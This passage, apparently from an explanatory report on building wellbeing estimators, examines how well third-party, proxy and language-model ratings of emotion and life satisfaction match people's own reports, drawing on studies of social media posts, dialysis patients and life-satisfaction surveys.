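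The pilot also offers a way to find a zero point, which rankings lack. When participants were asked where they would be on the scale if they were equally satisfied and dissatisfied with their lives, 70% chose 5 out of 10. A similar question about a single experience could show where people draw the line between unpleasant and pleasant.

### Which errors average out

Random slips and passing moods mostly average out across many reports, provided that they are unrelated to the situation.

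Differences in how people use a rating scale average out if they are unrelated to the situations people report on. If half the people at every kind of event rate one point too high and half rate one point too low, the average is unaffected. But if people with different rating habits tend to be in different situations, the model's scores will be biased. Suppose people in one country add a point to every rating, and they supply 80% of the reports about street festivals but only 20% of those about garden parties. If both events are equally pleasant, the model will still score festivals 0.6 points higher.

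People in different countries may well use rating scales differently. Benjamin and colleagues cite a 2018 study which found that countries' average wellbeing reports are related to the pass marks in their schools, presumably because both reflect local habits in using scales. Scale use also varies within a country. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that some people use only a few focal values of a life satisfaction scale, and that education predicts who does this. Ignoring this habit biases estimates of how education and income relate to life satisfaction, and a model trained on the raw answers could learn the same bias.

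Builders who have many reports from each person, as in experience sampling, can subtract the person's average from each report. This removes any constant shift in how the person uses the scale, so the model learns which parts of the day were better or worse for them. It doesn't correct for how much they stretch or compress the scale, and it also removes real differences in average wellbeing between people. If the residents of a badly run care home feel miserable all day, subtracting their averages will make their days look ordinary. The method is therefore better suited to estimators that compare activities than to those that compare care homes.

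### People who don't or can't report

Some people are unable or unwilling to take part, and studies also restrict whom they recruit. Krueger and Schkade's sample included only employed women, and Kleinberg and colleagues recruited only Twitter users. People in intensive care with COVID-19 were unlikely to join an online study about worry. Quality checks can remove more people. Only 3,358 of the 5,970 people who completed Benjamin and colleagues' survey were in the main sample. Such checks might disproportionately remove people who are tired or unwell, because they may find it harder to concentrate.

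Missing reports bias the average if the people who don't answer feel differently from those who do. Suppose 70% of a care home's residents can report and give an average of 6, while the other 30% would give an average of 4 if they could. The true average is 5.4, but asking the first group more often would still give about 6. Reweighting by age or sex won't help either if the residents who can't answer feel worse than those of the same age and sex who can.

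Infants and many people with severe cognitive impairment can't answer a questionnaire, so someone else has to judge how they feel, usually a parent, another relative or a nurse. These *proxy reports* are third-party ratings, but the rater knows much more than a stranger who has only a two-sentence description. For example, a daughter may know that her father hums when he is content and goes quiet when he is in pain.

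Her own choices and feelings may also bias her report. If she chose the care home, she may find it hard to believe that he hates it, and if she is exhausted, she may assume that he is too. Asking several people who know him in different ways can expose some of these errors, though relatives and nurses may all share a mistaken idea of what it is like to have dementia.

A builder can test proxies on people who can still report, for instance by comparing what residents with mild dementia say about lunch with what their carers say. Even good agreement might not carry over to residents with severe dementia, who can't tell their carers how they feel. If some residents can still answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether they like the music, the builder can check the carers' ratings against those answers. For an infant, the builder has only behaviour, such as crying or feeding, and other people's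 interpretations of it.

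## How closely third-party ratings match first-person reports

Researchers can check an outsider's rating by comparing it with what the person reported about the same case. Few datasets allow this, because most contain only the outsiders' labels. In those that do, readers' ratings usually match writers' own reports better than chance, but they tend to match other readers' ratings more closely.

### Authors and readers of social media posts

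Li and colleagues had 123 social media users in the US submit a total of 729 posts they had written in the past year and label each with any of 27 emotions, or as neutral. For each post, six strangers saw a screenshot and chose the emotions they thought its author had expressed. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and the other three differed on at least two of these. Five language models, all released by 2024, did the same task.

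Kappa between the majority label and the author's label ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. The scores in this table are averages across emotions, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

| Majority vote of | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three similar raters | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Three dissimilar raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Five language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

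The models scored higher because they found more of the emotions that authors had chosen, with about the same precision.

The voting rule slightly understates the human raters' accuracy. An emotion passes only if at least two of the three raters tick it. If each rater independently has a 39% chance of ticking an emotion that the author chose, that emotion will pass only 34% of the time. If one rater ticks joy, another excitement and the third optimism, no emotion passes, even though all three thought the author was happy.

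Majority voting also exaggerates the benefit of resembling the author. The median F1 across posts was 0 for the majority labels of dissimilar raters and 0.29 for those of similar raters. But when Li and colleagues scored raters individually, the averages were 0.28 and 0.30. Sharing an author's age group, gender and race therefore helped only a little.

A wellbeing estimator doesn't need to distinguish joy from excitement. When Li and colleagues merged the labels into seven broad groups, F1 rose to 0.47 for similar raters, 0.45 for dissimilar raters and 0.54 for the models. Fewer categories make chance matches more likely, but kappa, which corrects for chance, also rose, to between 0.15 and 0.6 for the human raters. Raters mostly confused pleasant emotions with each other and unpleasant emotions with each other, so they probably disagreed with authors about valence less than these scores suggest,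 though the researchers didn't measure valence separately.

The writers labelled the emotions they believed their posts expressed, which can differ from what they felt. Someone who congratulates an ex on their wedding might tick joy while feeling miserable, and a rater who also ticks joy would count as correct. Raters might have done worse if the writers had reported their feelings instead.

Some authors seem to have drawn on their feelings anyway. One posted "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and chose love, excitement and optimism, although the text shows little optimism. Others chose neutral for posts that sounded emotional. Two of the researchers looked for labels they could not reasonably justify from the post, and the team flagged 9.2% of the authors' labels. The team kept them in the analysis because outsiders can't verify what an author felt.

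### Anger and trust that readers miss

For *WRIME*, Kajiwara, Chu and colleagues (2021) recruited 50 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing site to label their own social media posts. The writers scored eight emotions in each post from 0 (none) to 3 (strong), and the same three readers then scored all 17,000 posts. Some posts were up to nine years old, so the writers may have misremembered how they felt. The readers scored the emotions they "received" from each post, which they could have taken to mean either what the writer seemed to feel or what they felt when reading it.

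Kajiwara and colleagues measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences in score more heavily than small ones. In the table below, the first column gives the average agreement between readers across the three pairs, and the second gives the average agreement between the writers and each of the three readers. The last column, calculated from their label counts, compares the readers' average score for each emotion with the writers'.

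| Emotion | Two readers | One reader and the writer | Average of the readers and the writer | Readers' average score as a share of writers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 78% |
| Sadness | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 71% |
| Anticipation | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 84% |
| Disgust | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 97% |
| Surprise | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 92% |
| Fear | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 92% |
| Anger | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 33% |
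| Trust | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 22% |

For joy, the readers' average agreed with the writer about as well as two readers agreed with each other. Readers agreed with each other almost as well on anger as on joy, but they agreed much less with the writer, and averaging their scores barely improved that agreement. They seem to have missed the anger in many of the same posts, since averaging should have helped more if each reader had missed different posts at random. When a writer reported strong anger, a reader gave it a 0 in 59% of cases, compared with 18% for strong joy.

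On trust, the readers disagreed with each other as well as with the writers. For fear and disgust, the readers' average scores were close to the writers', but agreement on individual posts was only moderate. A model trained on these readers' ratings could get the overall level of fear about right while attributing much of it to the wrong posts.

A wellbeing score may not change much when readers miss one emotion. One writer, whose flat tyre may have been caused by vandalism, reported strong sadness and anger. The readers gave sadness a 2 or 3 and anger a 0 or 1. They missed most of the anger but would still have rated the experience as unpleasant.

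### How averaging affects the counts

A later, expanded version of WRIME appears to show a much larger gap between writers and readers. Nakagawa, Kitada and Iyatomi (2022), in *Expressions Causing Differences in Emotion Recognition in Social Networking Service Documents*, counted scores of 2 or 3 in the dataset's 43,200 posts. Writers gave 3,040 such scores for anger and 5,167 for trust, while the counts for readers were 543 and 185.

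But each reader score in this comparison is the average of three people's scores. If one reader gives a post 3 for anger and the others give it 0, the average is 1, so the strong score isn't counted. *Performance Evaluation of Emotion Classification in Japanese Using RoBERTa and DeBERTa* (Takenaka, 2025) lists the averages as whole numbers that add up to the same totals, which suggests rounding. If the dataset rounds to the nearest whole number, the three scores must sum to at least 5 for the average to count as strong, so two scores of 2 and a 0 would not be enough.

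Averaging the readers' scores for each post explains less than a quarter of the difference between 3,040 and 543 strong anger scores. Averaging doesn't change the readers' mean across all posts, apart from rounding. Nakagawa and colleagues report a mean anger score of 0.234 for writers and about 0.05 for each reader, which comes to about 2,200 points per reader over 43,200 posts. Since a strong score is at least two points, the typical reader can have given at most about 1,100 of them.

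Averaging probably matters more for trust. In the original 17,000 posts, writers gave 2,156 strong trust scores and individual readers gave between 365 and 614, or 17% to 28% as many. In the expanded dataset, the readers' averaged scores included less than 4% as many strong trust scores as the writers' scores did. Readers rarely saw trust in the same posts, so one reader's strong score was usually averaged with two low ones. The additional posts may also have differed from the original ones.

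Averaging the readers' ratings raised overall agreement with writers from 0.46 to 0.52 by removing some of the individual readers' noise. But it also pulls extreme scores towards the middle when readers disagree, so the averaged labels will include fewer very good and very bad scores than the individual ratings did.

Nakagawa and colleagues also studied "hidden-anger" posts, in which the writer's anger score exceeded the readers' by at least 2. In one example, McDonald's staff told the writer that they had no hamburgers, and the writer ordered a cheeseburger in disbelief. The writer rated their own anger 2, and all three readers rated it 0. Hidden-anger posts made up about 6% of the test set (493 posts). Readers almost never overestimated anger by as much, so the errors won't cancel out when averaged over many posts.

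Posts may contain clues to this anger that readers overlook. Nakagawa and colleagues trained a language model that would score a hidden-anger post higher than a post without hidden anger about 77% of the time. Words such as "really" and "but" were more common in the posts it detected. However, the researchers split the posts at random between training and testing, so the same writers probably appeared in both. The model may partly have learned to recognise writers who often reported anger.

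### Reconstructing an event from a sentence or two

*Dimensional Modeling of Emotions with Appraisal Theories* (Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger, 2022) introduced crowd-enVENT, a dataset of 6,600 short descriptions of events from people's lives. Each writer recalled an event in which they had felt a given emotion, such as pride or disgust, or no particular emotion. They also rated the event on 21 *appraisals*, which are judgments such as how pleasant it was or how far the writer had caused it.

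The researchers selected 1,200 of the descriptions and removed words that named the emotion. Five readers of each text then imagined being the writer and guessed the writer's emotion and appraisals. The readers whose appraisals came closest to the writers' received a £5 bonus, which gave readers a reason to give the writer's view rather than their own.

Readers chose the writer's emotion 50% of the time, and two readers agreed with each other 52% of the time. With 13 options, random guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The task was easier in one respect, because writers had chosen each event to fit a single emotion. But it counted some reasonable answers as wrong. If a writer felt both joy and pride after learning a song on the guitar, only the emotion in the writer's prompt was correct.

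Readers were less accurate about the appraisals. On the five-point scale, the typical (root-mean-square) difference was 1.57 points between a reader and the writer, and 1.48 between two readers. Always answering 3 would give an error of 1.41 if writers' answers were spread evenly from 1 to 5.

Averages over many events matched much better. When Troiano and colleagues grouped the events by the writer's emotion, the readers' average pleasantness rating was within 0.4 points of the writers' in every group. They conclude that readers' annotations are reliable, and the result supports this for group averages. But as with reconstructed days, similar averages don't show that the labels match case by case.

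Writers' and readers' average ratings of *unpleasantness* were also close, except for events that had left the writer with no particular emotion, where they differed by 0.8 points. Some of these events would upset most people. For example, one writer felt no particular emotion about breaking up with their partner, but all five readers guessed sadness.

### Raters who agree and are wrong

The break-up is one of many texts on which all five readers gave the same wrong answer. In Troiano and colleagues' numbered examples of texts on which the readers all agreed, the numbers go up to 210 for texts where the readers matched the writer and 52 for texts where they didn't, so unanimous readers were apparently wrong about one time in five.

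Many of these mistakes, such as choosing joy instead of pride, would hardly affect a wellbeing score, but others would. For example, a writer felt proud of having organised a funeral service for an aunt, yet all five readers chose sadness. In three of the 19 misread texts that the researchers print, readers confused a pleasant emotion with an unpleasant one, and in two they chose anger or sadness when the writer had reported no emotion. The researchers chose these texts for their unusually high or low agreement on appraisals, so the proportions may not hold for the rest.

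An older study of facial expressions, Ekman (1972), found a much larger gap between agreement and accuracy. As Troiano and colleagues describe it, Japanese and American observers judged the emotions of people they saw. Agreement within the two groups was 0.79 and 0.86, but accuracy, measured against what the people had actually felt, was 0.57 and 0.62, where guessing would give 0.50.

A gap like this doesn't prove that raters share an error. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that average experiences vary between situations with a variance of 4, and that people in the same situation also vary around that average with a variance of 4. People report without error. Raters know the average for every situation, but each adds individual noise with a variance of 1. The correlations are:

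two raters = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80

a rater and the person = 4 / √((4 + 1) × (4 + 4)) = 0.63

The only reason the raters agree more with each other than with the person they're rating is that they can't see how this person differs from others in the same situation.

Now add a shared rater error that varies between situations with a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the true averages:

two raters = (4 + 1) / (4 + 1 + 1) = 0.83

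a rater and the person = 4 / √((4 + 1 + 1) × (4 + 4)) = 0.58

The raters have become less accurate even though they agree with each other more, so a builder who chose between two sets of instructions by agreement alone would pick the worse one.

Averaging scores over thousands of cases can help separate the two explanations, because differences between individuals mostly cancel out. In the expanded WRIME dataset, the writers' average anger score was more than four times the readers', which is hard to explain by a few unusual writers. The readers may have shared an error, or many of them may have answered a different question, such as whether the post made *them* angry. Writers and readers may also have used the scale differently, but this alone wouldn't explain why the gap was large for anger and almost absent for disgust.

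### What affects how well readers match writers

Agreement on the same emotion can vary greatly between studies. Anger was among the emotions on which readers and writers agreed most in the US study by Li and colleagues, but WRIME's readers missed most of the anger its writers reported. This may be because the US writers labelled what their posts expressed, while WRIME's Japanese writers labelled what they had felt. Someone who was furious but wrote a calm post would count as angry only in WRIME. The studies also covered different languages and platforms, so we can't be sure that what writers were asked to label made the difference.

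Some emotions seem hard to identify because they depend on what happened before. In the US study, relief was among the emotions on which readers agreed least with authors. A reader who sees "home at last" may not know whether the author has escaped danger or had a long day at work.

How much context raters see may also affect how well their ratings match. Many of the worst-matched posts in the US study came from Reddit discussions, and the raters hadn't seen the rest of the conversation. The descriptions in crowd-enVENT averaged only about 20 words. One writer had been afraid when "going in to hospital". All five readers guessed fear, but their appraisals were typically more than two points from the writer's. The readers couldn't tell from the text whether the writer was there for planned surgery, after an accident or to visit someone. None of these studies gave some raters more context than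 others for the same case, so they didn't measure how much more context would help.

Similarity to the writer also made little difference in crowd-enVENT. Readers chose the same emotion as the writer 51% of the time when the two shared a gender and 50% of the time when they did not. Readers close to the writer's age did no better than others. Readers who said they had been through something similar made slightly larger errors on the appraisals. Troiano and colleagues suggest that these readers' own memories may bias them, while readers without such experience rely on the text alone.

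### Why friends may do better than strangers

All the raters in these studies were strangers to the writers. Friends, like the relatives who give proxy reports, know the person's habits. A friend may know that someone writes "fine, whatever" only when she is furious. A stranger would learn much less from knowing her age, gender and race.

In the model of reports and ratings, a friend has a larger x than a stranger. With the variances above, the ratings of a stranger who knew the exact average for every situation would have a correlation of 0.71 with people's reports, the same as the perfect estimator earlier. If a friend could also predict half of the variation between people in the same situation, the correlation would be √(6/8), or 0.87.

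Friends have a further advantage in judging someone's overall wellbeing, because they have seen the person on many occasions. Suppose someone's feelings vary around their usual level with a standard deviation of 2 points. A stranger who reads about one evening, and judges that evening perfectly, will typically misjudge the person's usual level by about 2 points. A friend who judges 25 unrelated and representative occasions equally well would be off by about 0.4. But the occasions friends see may not be representative, since friends often meet at parties and on holiday.

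Close agreement between friends' ratings and self-reports can also be misleading, because friends often know what the person has said about their own life. If a man tells everyone that he loves his job, his friends will probably rate his working life highly, and so will he when a researcher asks. The ratings could agree even if he dreads going to work.

A builder could measure how much a friend's knowledge of a person adds by choosing events the person hasn't discussed with the raters, showing friends and strangers the same descriptions, and comparing both groups' ratings with the person's reports. If the friends' ratings are closer, the friends must be using what they know about the person, since they haven't heard the person's account of the events.

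## Why outside raters misjudge other people's experience

Raters can know the facts of a situation and still misjudge how good it is for the person in it. They may correctly predict which parts of someone's life are pleasant but give those parts the wrong weight. If most raters do this in the same way, the result is shared rater error, which hiring more raters won't remove. Psychologists have studied several such mistakes by comparing outsiders' judgments with reports from the people concerned.

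### Attention to what the description mentions

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California. Some rated their own satisfaction with life overall and with 11 aspects of it, from −5 to 5. Others predicted the ratings that a student with their own values and interests would give at one of the other universities. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, adjusted for demographic differences.

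| Aspect of life | Students' own ratings | Midwesterners' predictions | Californians' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Both groups were roughly right about the climate but wrongly expected Californian students to be more satisfied with their lives. Schkade and Kahneman call this a *focusing illusion*, in which people who attend to one part of something give it too much weight when they judge the whole. When the researchers adjusted for predicted satisfaction with climate, Californians' predicted advantage in overall satisfaction was no longer statistically significant.

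Both groups predicted that students would feel safer in the Midwest, which doesn't fit well with the alternative explanation that raters thought of California as better and marked up everything about it.

The raters were wrong about life satisfaction, but they may have been closer to the truth about daily feelings. Schkade and Kahneman think the regions' climates produce differences in pleasure that people don't consider when they judge their lives as a whole. A student in Los Angeles might enjoy every walk to class but forget those walks when she rates her life in a survey. The study didn't measure moods, so someone who equates wellbeing with pleasure can't tell from it how wrong the raters were.

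A short scenario encourages raters to focus too much on the unusual part of a situation because it mentions little else. Someone who reads "my neighbour plays the drums" will probably imagine an evening of drumming, while the person living next to the drummer spends most of the evening cooking and watching television. Exaggerating the noise may do no harm when raters rank two versions of the same evening, because the quiet version should come first even if the drums make the evening only slightly worse. The exaggeration matters when an estimator has to compare the drums with something else, such as a long commute.

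People who live through a situation can make the same mistake if a survey directs their attention to one detail. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study that asked college students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was 0.12 when the happiness question came first and 0.66 when it came second. Researchers who collect first-person reports should therefore ask for the overall rating before the details.

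### Neglect of adaptation

People often get used to a lasting change, and outsiders tend to underestimate how much. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) compared 49 people with kidney failure with 49 healthy people of similar age, race, sex and education. Most of the patients needed about three hours on a blood-filtering machine three times a week.

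Participants carried a handheld computer for seven days. It beeped at a random moment in each 90-minute or two-hour block of the day, and they rated their mood just before the beep from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). In interviews, they also estimated how much time they spent in each mood, or would spend in it if their health were different.

| Average mood (−2 to 2) | Patients | Healthy people |
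|---|---|---|
| Measured during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Recalled at the end of the week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagined for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagined for life without kidney disease | 1.16 | Not asked |

The healthy people expected life on dialysis to be unpleasant on average, but the patients' moods were pleasant on average. The healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about one point. The difference between the two groups' measured moods was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 0.3 points.

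Nearly all the healthy people were told to imagine they had already been on dialysis for at least a year, so reminding raters that a condition is long-standing isn't enough to correct the error. The healthy people also remembered their own week as 0.23 points worse than the moods they had recorded. Underrating everyone's mood by that much would explain only about a fifth of their error about the patients.

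Patients made a similar mistake in the other direction. They thought they would have been much happier without kidney disease, but the healthy people's moods were barely better than theirs. Even people who live with an illness evidently misjudge how much it affects their happiness.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, so the sample might have left out the most miserable. But many of those who declined answered a short questionnaire, and they rated their mood in a typical week at 0.74, about the same as the participants' measured mood. The study couldn't include patients who had stopped treatment or died.

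Schkade and Kahneman suggest that people judge what it is like to *be* paraplegic by imagining what it is like to *become* paraplegic. This matters for datasets like ETHICS because a scenario such as "the doctor told me I need dialysis" describes a change. Raters may judge well how the patient feels on hearing the news, but an estimator that applied their label to the patient's third year of treatment would be applying it to a different situation.

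### Distress that people hide

Outsiders can also miss distress because people hide it. In *Misery Has More Company Than People Think* (Jordan, Monin and colleagues, 2011), people described their negative emotions as more private or hidden than their positive ones. They also underestimated how many of their peers had common negative experiences, but not how many had common positive ones. Even for peers they knew well, they underestimated negative emotions and overestimated positive ones, so knowing someone well doesn't fully solve the problem.

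Observers seem to overrate distress when it is visible. In the first study in *Directional bias in interpersonal emotion perception* (Genzer, Rubin and colleagues, 2025), 201 Americans read short accounts of other people's negative or neutral memories and rated the writers' emotions from 1 to 7. They rated negative emotions about 0.40 points higher than the writers did, and positive emotions about the same. Strangers who watched videos or listened to someone live also overrated negative emotions more than positive ones. The effect was weaker for couples who rated each other's daily moods, and it was statistically significant in only one of two samples.

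A floor effect could explain some of this overrating, because any wrong guess is too high when the writer gave an emotion the lowest score. But happiness was probably low in most of the negative stories too, and readers didn't overrate the positive emotions. A general habit of choosing high numbers is also unlikely, because when Genzer and colleagues had listeners rate their own reactions to a story, the ratings were on average about as intense as the storyteller's.

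The two findings are compatible because one concerns how often people feel bad and the other how intensely they feel it. *The Complex Misestimation of Others' Emotions* (2025), a preregistered replication of part of Jordan and colleagues' work, reports that people underestimated how common others' emotions were and overestimated their intensity. This may help explain why WRIME's readers missed so much anger while Genzer and colleagues' readers saw too much. WRIME's writers had posted whatever they liked, but Genzer and colleagues' American writers were recalling emotional events at the researchers' request.

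A model trained on ratings with both errors would exaggerate the difference in wellbeing between people at a funeral and people at an office lunch, and it would miss the distress of someone at the lunch who is waiting for a biopsy result.

Genzer and colleagues treat self-reports as the truth, but acknowledge that they can't tell whether observers overestimate distress or storytellers under-report it. They doubt that under-reporting explains the whole gap between the two ratings, because the gap appeared in different settings and people sometimes exaggerate their distress.

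### Stereotypes and similar experience

Raters' estimates of distress can depend on who is in the scene. *Race-Based Biases in Judgments of Social Pain* reports that people judged Black targets to be less sensitive than White targets to painful social events, such as rejection, and to need less support to cope. If a description reveals someone's race, a model trained on such judgments could learn to rate the same snub as less unpleasant for a Black person than for a White person.

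Hiring raters who have been through something similar may not prevent these errors. *Having "Been There" Doesn't Mean I Care* found that people who had endured a distressing event, such as bullying, judged someone who failed to cope with a similar event more harshly than other people did. Judging someone's coping harshly is different from underestimating their suffering, but a rater who thinks "I got through it" may be inclined to do both. In crowd-enVENT, too, readers with similar experiences were no better than others at reconstructing the writer's view. Asking these people how their own experience felt is probably safer than asking them to rate someone else's.

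### The dispute over illness and disability

For many illnesses and disabilities, healthy people rate quality of life lower than the people who have them do. In a 1978 study by Sackett and Torrance, cited by Riis and colleagues, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people rated it at 0.39. Researchers disagree about which rating is more accurate.

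Outsiders may be wrong because they focus on a person's condition and neglect how people adapt to it. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often paraplegic people are in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic person estimated 32% of the time for good moods and 43% for bad ones. Those with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 53% and 20%. The second group may have been more optimistic out of loyalty, and the study didn't ask paraplegic people themselves. But Schkade and Kahneman cite earlier research in which people's feelings were mostly positive within weeks of a paralysing accident.

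The dialysis study provides good evidence, at least for its patients, against two reasons why the self-reports might instead be too high. Patients might exaggerate their wellbeing to reassure the people who look after them, or they might remember their best moments and forget long stretches of mild misery. But when the dialysis patients recorded their moods on a device several times a day, those moods were nearly as good as healthy people's, and the patients' memories of the week matched the records almost exactly.

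A change in how patients use the scale is harder to rule out. After many bad days, a patient may call an afternoon "very pleasant" when she would once have called it "slightly pleasant". After surgery, for instance, some transplant patients rate their earlier lives lower than they did at the time. They may have returned to a stricter standard, or they may be misremembering.

The dialysis study contains another possible sign of changed standards. Patients rated their own health much lower than healthy people rated theirs, yet both groups gave the same average rating for tiredness, 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 6. Some patients who declined to take part had said that their treatment left them too tired to fill in a questionnaire. The tiredness may have been limited to treatment days, or the patients may have come to regard some fatigue as normal.

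Riis and colleagues doubt that changed standards explain why patients report better moods than healthy people predict. In their earlier work, the disagreement between patients and healthy people grew when the scale's points had clearer definitions, and it persisted on scales designed to prevent such shifts. The mood scale also had a labelled neutral point, and healthy people predicted moods below it while patients reported moods above it. Changed standards could explain this only if patients were calling unpleasant feelings pleasant, which is a bigger change than confusing "slightly" with "very".

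People who say that patients have "lowered their expectations" can mean that patients use the rating scale differently or that they now enjoy different things. If a patient gives the same dull afternoon a higher number, her report is misleading. If she has come to enjoy quiet afternoons, a hedonist should accept the higher number, though an objective-list theorist could still say that she has lost something valuable, such as the chance to travel. Riis and colleagues agree that healthy people may fear illness for its effects on meaning, achievement and identity as well as on mood.

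### Patients' and the public's valuations

Health economists face a similar choice when they measure the benefits of treatments in quality-adjusted life years. They multiply each year of life by a weight, where 1 means full health and 0 means a state as bad as being dead. The weight for dialysis could come from dialysis patients or from members of the public who imagine being on dialysis.

If we treat the two ratings from 1978 as weights, ten years on dialysis would count as 5.6 quality-adjusted years using the patients' rating and 3.9 using the healthy people's rating.

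| Treatment | Gain using patients' weight | Gain using healthy people's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ten extra years on dialysis for someone who would otherwise die | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| A cure that replaces ten years on dialysis with ten healthy years | 4.4 | 6.1 |

Using patients' weights therefore places more value on keeping people with kidney failure alive, while using the public's weights places more value on preventing or curing the disease. When patients report a good life, a cure looks less valuable, which may seem unfair to those who have coped well.

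The argument for using the public's weights is that the public pays for the health service, may need any of the treatments, and has no stake in one particular disease. But patients know what the condition is like, and Riis and colleagues warn that the public's mistakes could lead policymakers to spend money where it does little for people's wellbeing. A compromise would be to tell members of the public what patients report before asking them to value the condition. For a model that estimates how people feel, patients' reports are the better label, because the public's valuation also reflects reasons for avoiding a condition other than how it feels.

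### A stranger's report against a description

People can predict how much they will enjoy an experience better from someone else's rating of it than by imagining it from a description. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert and colleagues (2009) asked undergraduate women to predict how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. According to Time, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile with his age, height, hometown and favourite things. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. The women who saw the rating made more accurate predictions.

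A second experiment, with 88 participants, found the same for reactions to an evaluation by peers. In both experiments, participants and independent judges mistakenly expected the description to be more useful.

The speed-date result is based on only 25 predictions. (Time gives the number of women as 33, perhaps because some of them supplied the ratings for others.) Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010) describes the improvement as a 30 to 60 percent greater chance of predicting accurately, but a guess on a 100-point scale is not simply right or wrong.

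Some of the benefit may have come from learning how women generally rated these dates. A woman who expects to give a 40 could improve her guess by hearing that another woman gave a date with a different man a 75. Giving some participants a rating of a different man would show how much of the benefit came from this general information.

The result still matters for choosing labels. The women with the profile knew their own tastes, yet they predicted their own enjoyment less accurately than women who had only a stranger's rating. An outside rater who imagines someone else's feelings from a description doesn't even have that knowledge. Another person's report reflects how the date went, including things no profile mentions, such as whether the man listened.

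In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, Gilbert put the conclusion more strongly: knowing how much someone else enjoyed an experience is better than knowing anything about the experience itself. This can't hold for every experience, because a stranger's report is a poor guide when people differ a lot. In the earlier example, people in the same situation vary with a standard deviation of 2, shared rater error is 0.8 and each rater's noise is 1.5. If people report without error, the typical errors in predicting a new person's experience are:

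one stranger's report = √(2² + 2²) = 2.83

one imagined rating = √(2² + 0.8² + 1.5²) = 2.62

The rating is slightly more accurate than a single report, but averaging two reports lowers their error to 2.45, which makes them more accurate than the rating. If people vary with a standard deviation of only 1, a single report has an error of 1.41, compared with 1.97 for the rating. A single report is more accurate whenever people differ from the average by less than raters do.

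An estimator trained on first-person reports can use many strangers' experiences as well as the description. One trained on ratings from annotators who only imagined the experience would learn to guess the way the women with the profile did.

### Where the errors should be largest

If these explanations are right, raters should make their largest errors about lasting conditions, such as chronic illness or life in a care home, because people adapt to them over time and pay them less attention than raters do. Raters should also make large errors about unfamiliar lives, where they have to fill gaps in their knowledge with stereotypes, and about situations whose stakes they can't see. For example, a rater may think a meeting is routine when the person in it sees it as the last chance to keep a job.

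Errors should be smaller for brief, common physical pleasures and pains, such as a hot shower or a stubbed toe. Most raters have felt these themselves, the person has little time to adapt, and the sensation takes up most of their attention while it lasts. The students' fairly accurate predictions about winter weather fit this pattern, although weather isn't brief.

Even a short experience can be hard to judge. A speed date lasts five minutes, but its pleasantness depends on how the two people get on, which raters can't tell from their profiles. An injury can also become harder to judge over time. Raters should be fairly accurate about a skateboarder's first minute with a broken wrist, and less accurate about his fourth week in a cast.

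## Language models as raters

When a language model estimates how a skateboarder with a broken wrist feels in his fourth week in a cast, it is giving a third-party rating. Like a human annotator, it has only the description to go on, but its training text probably contains more accounts of broken wrists than any annotator has read.

Some of those accounts are first-person, such as diaries, forum posts and complaints about itching. If a model's answer reflects many of them, it may come close to what people in casts report, just as women predicted how much they would enjoy a speed date better from another woman's rating than from the man's profile. But the same text contains guesses by people who have never broken a bone, and common beliefs about what makes people happy. The first-person accounts are also a skewed sample, because someone with an unbearable itch is more likely to post about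 it than someone who has stopped noticing the cast.

In the model of reports and ratings, the first-person accounts should move a language model's answers closer to m(x), while the common beliefs add to the shared error, b(x). Asking the same language model a hundred times averages out only the random variation in its answers. Adding other language models may not reduce b(x) much either, because companies train them on much of the same text.

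### Predicting life satisfaction in 64 countries

In *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues compared models' predictions of life satisfaction with people's own reports. They took 1,000 people from each of 64 countries in the World Values Survey and turned each person's answers into a profile of up to 46 items, including age, income, health and trust in the police. Four models, all released by early 2025, used these profiles to predict each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10. For comparison, the researchers fitted an ordinary linear regression to data from 80% of the people and tested it on the rest.

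The regression's mean absolute error was 1.37 points. GPT-4o mini and LLaMA 3.3 did best among the language models, with errors of 1.57, and Gemma 3 did worst, with 1.80. Pataranutaporn and colleagues compare the 0.43-point gap between Gemma 3 and the regression to the effect of unemployment or marriage on life satisfaction. The comparison overstates what the gap means, since a larger average error doesn't imply that a model's predictions are all too high or too low by that amount.

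A better baseline is to guess the average score for everyone. Answers in this survey have a standard deviation of about 2.2, so that guess would have an error of roughly 1.7 or 1.8. The best language models did a little better than that, and Gemma may have done no better.

The regression had a large advantage because the researchers fitted it to about 51,000 people's reports, while the language models were given no one's answer to the satisfaction question. This difference makes the comparison useful to builders, because a simple weighted sum fitted to first-person labels predicted people's answers better than language models that had only their general training.

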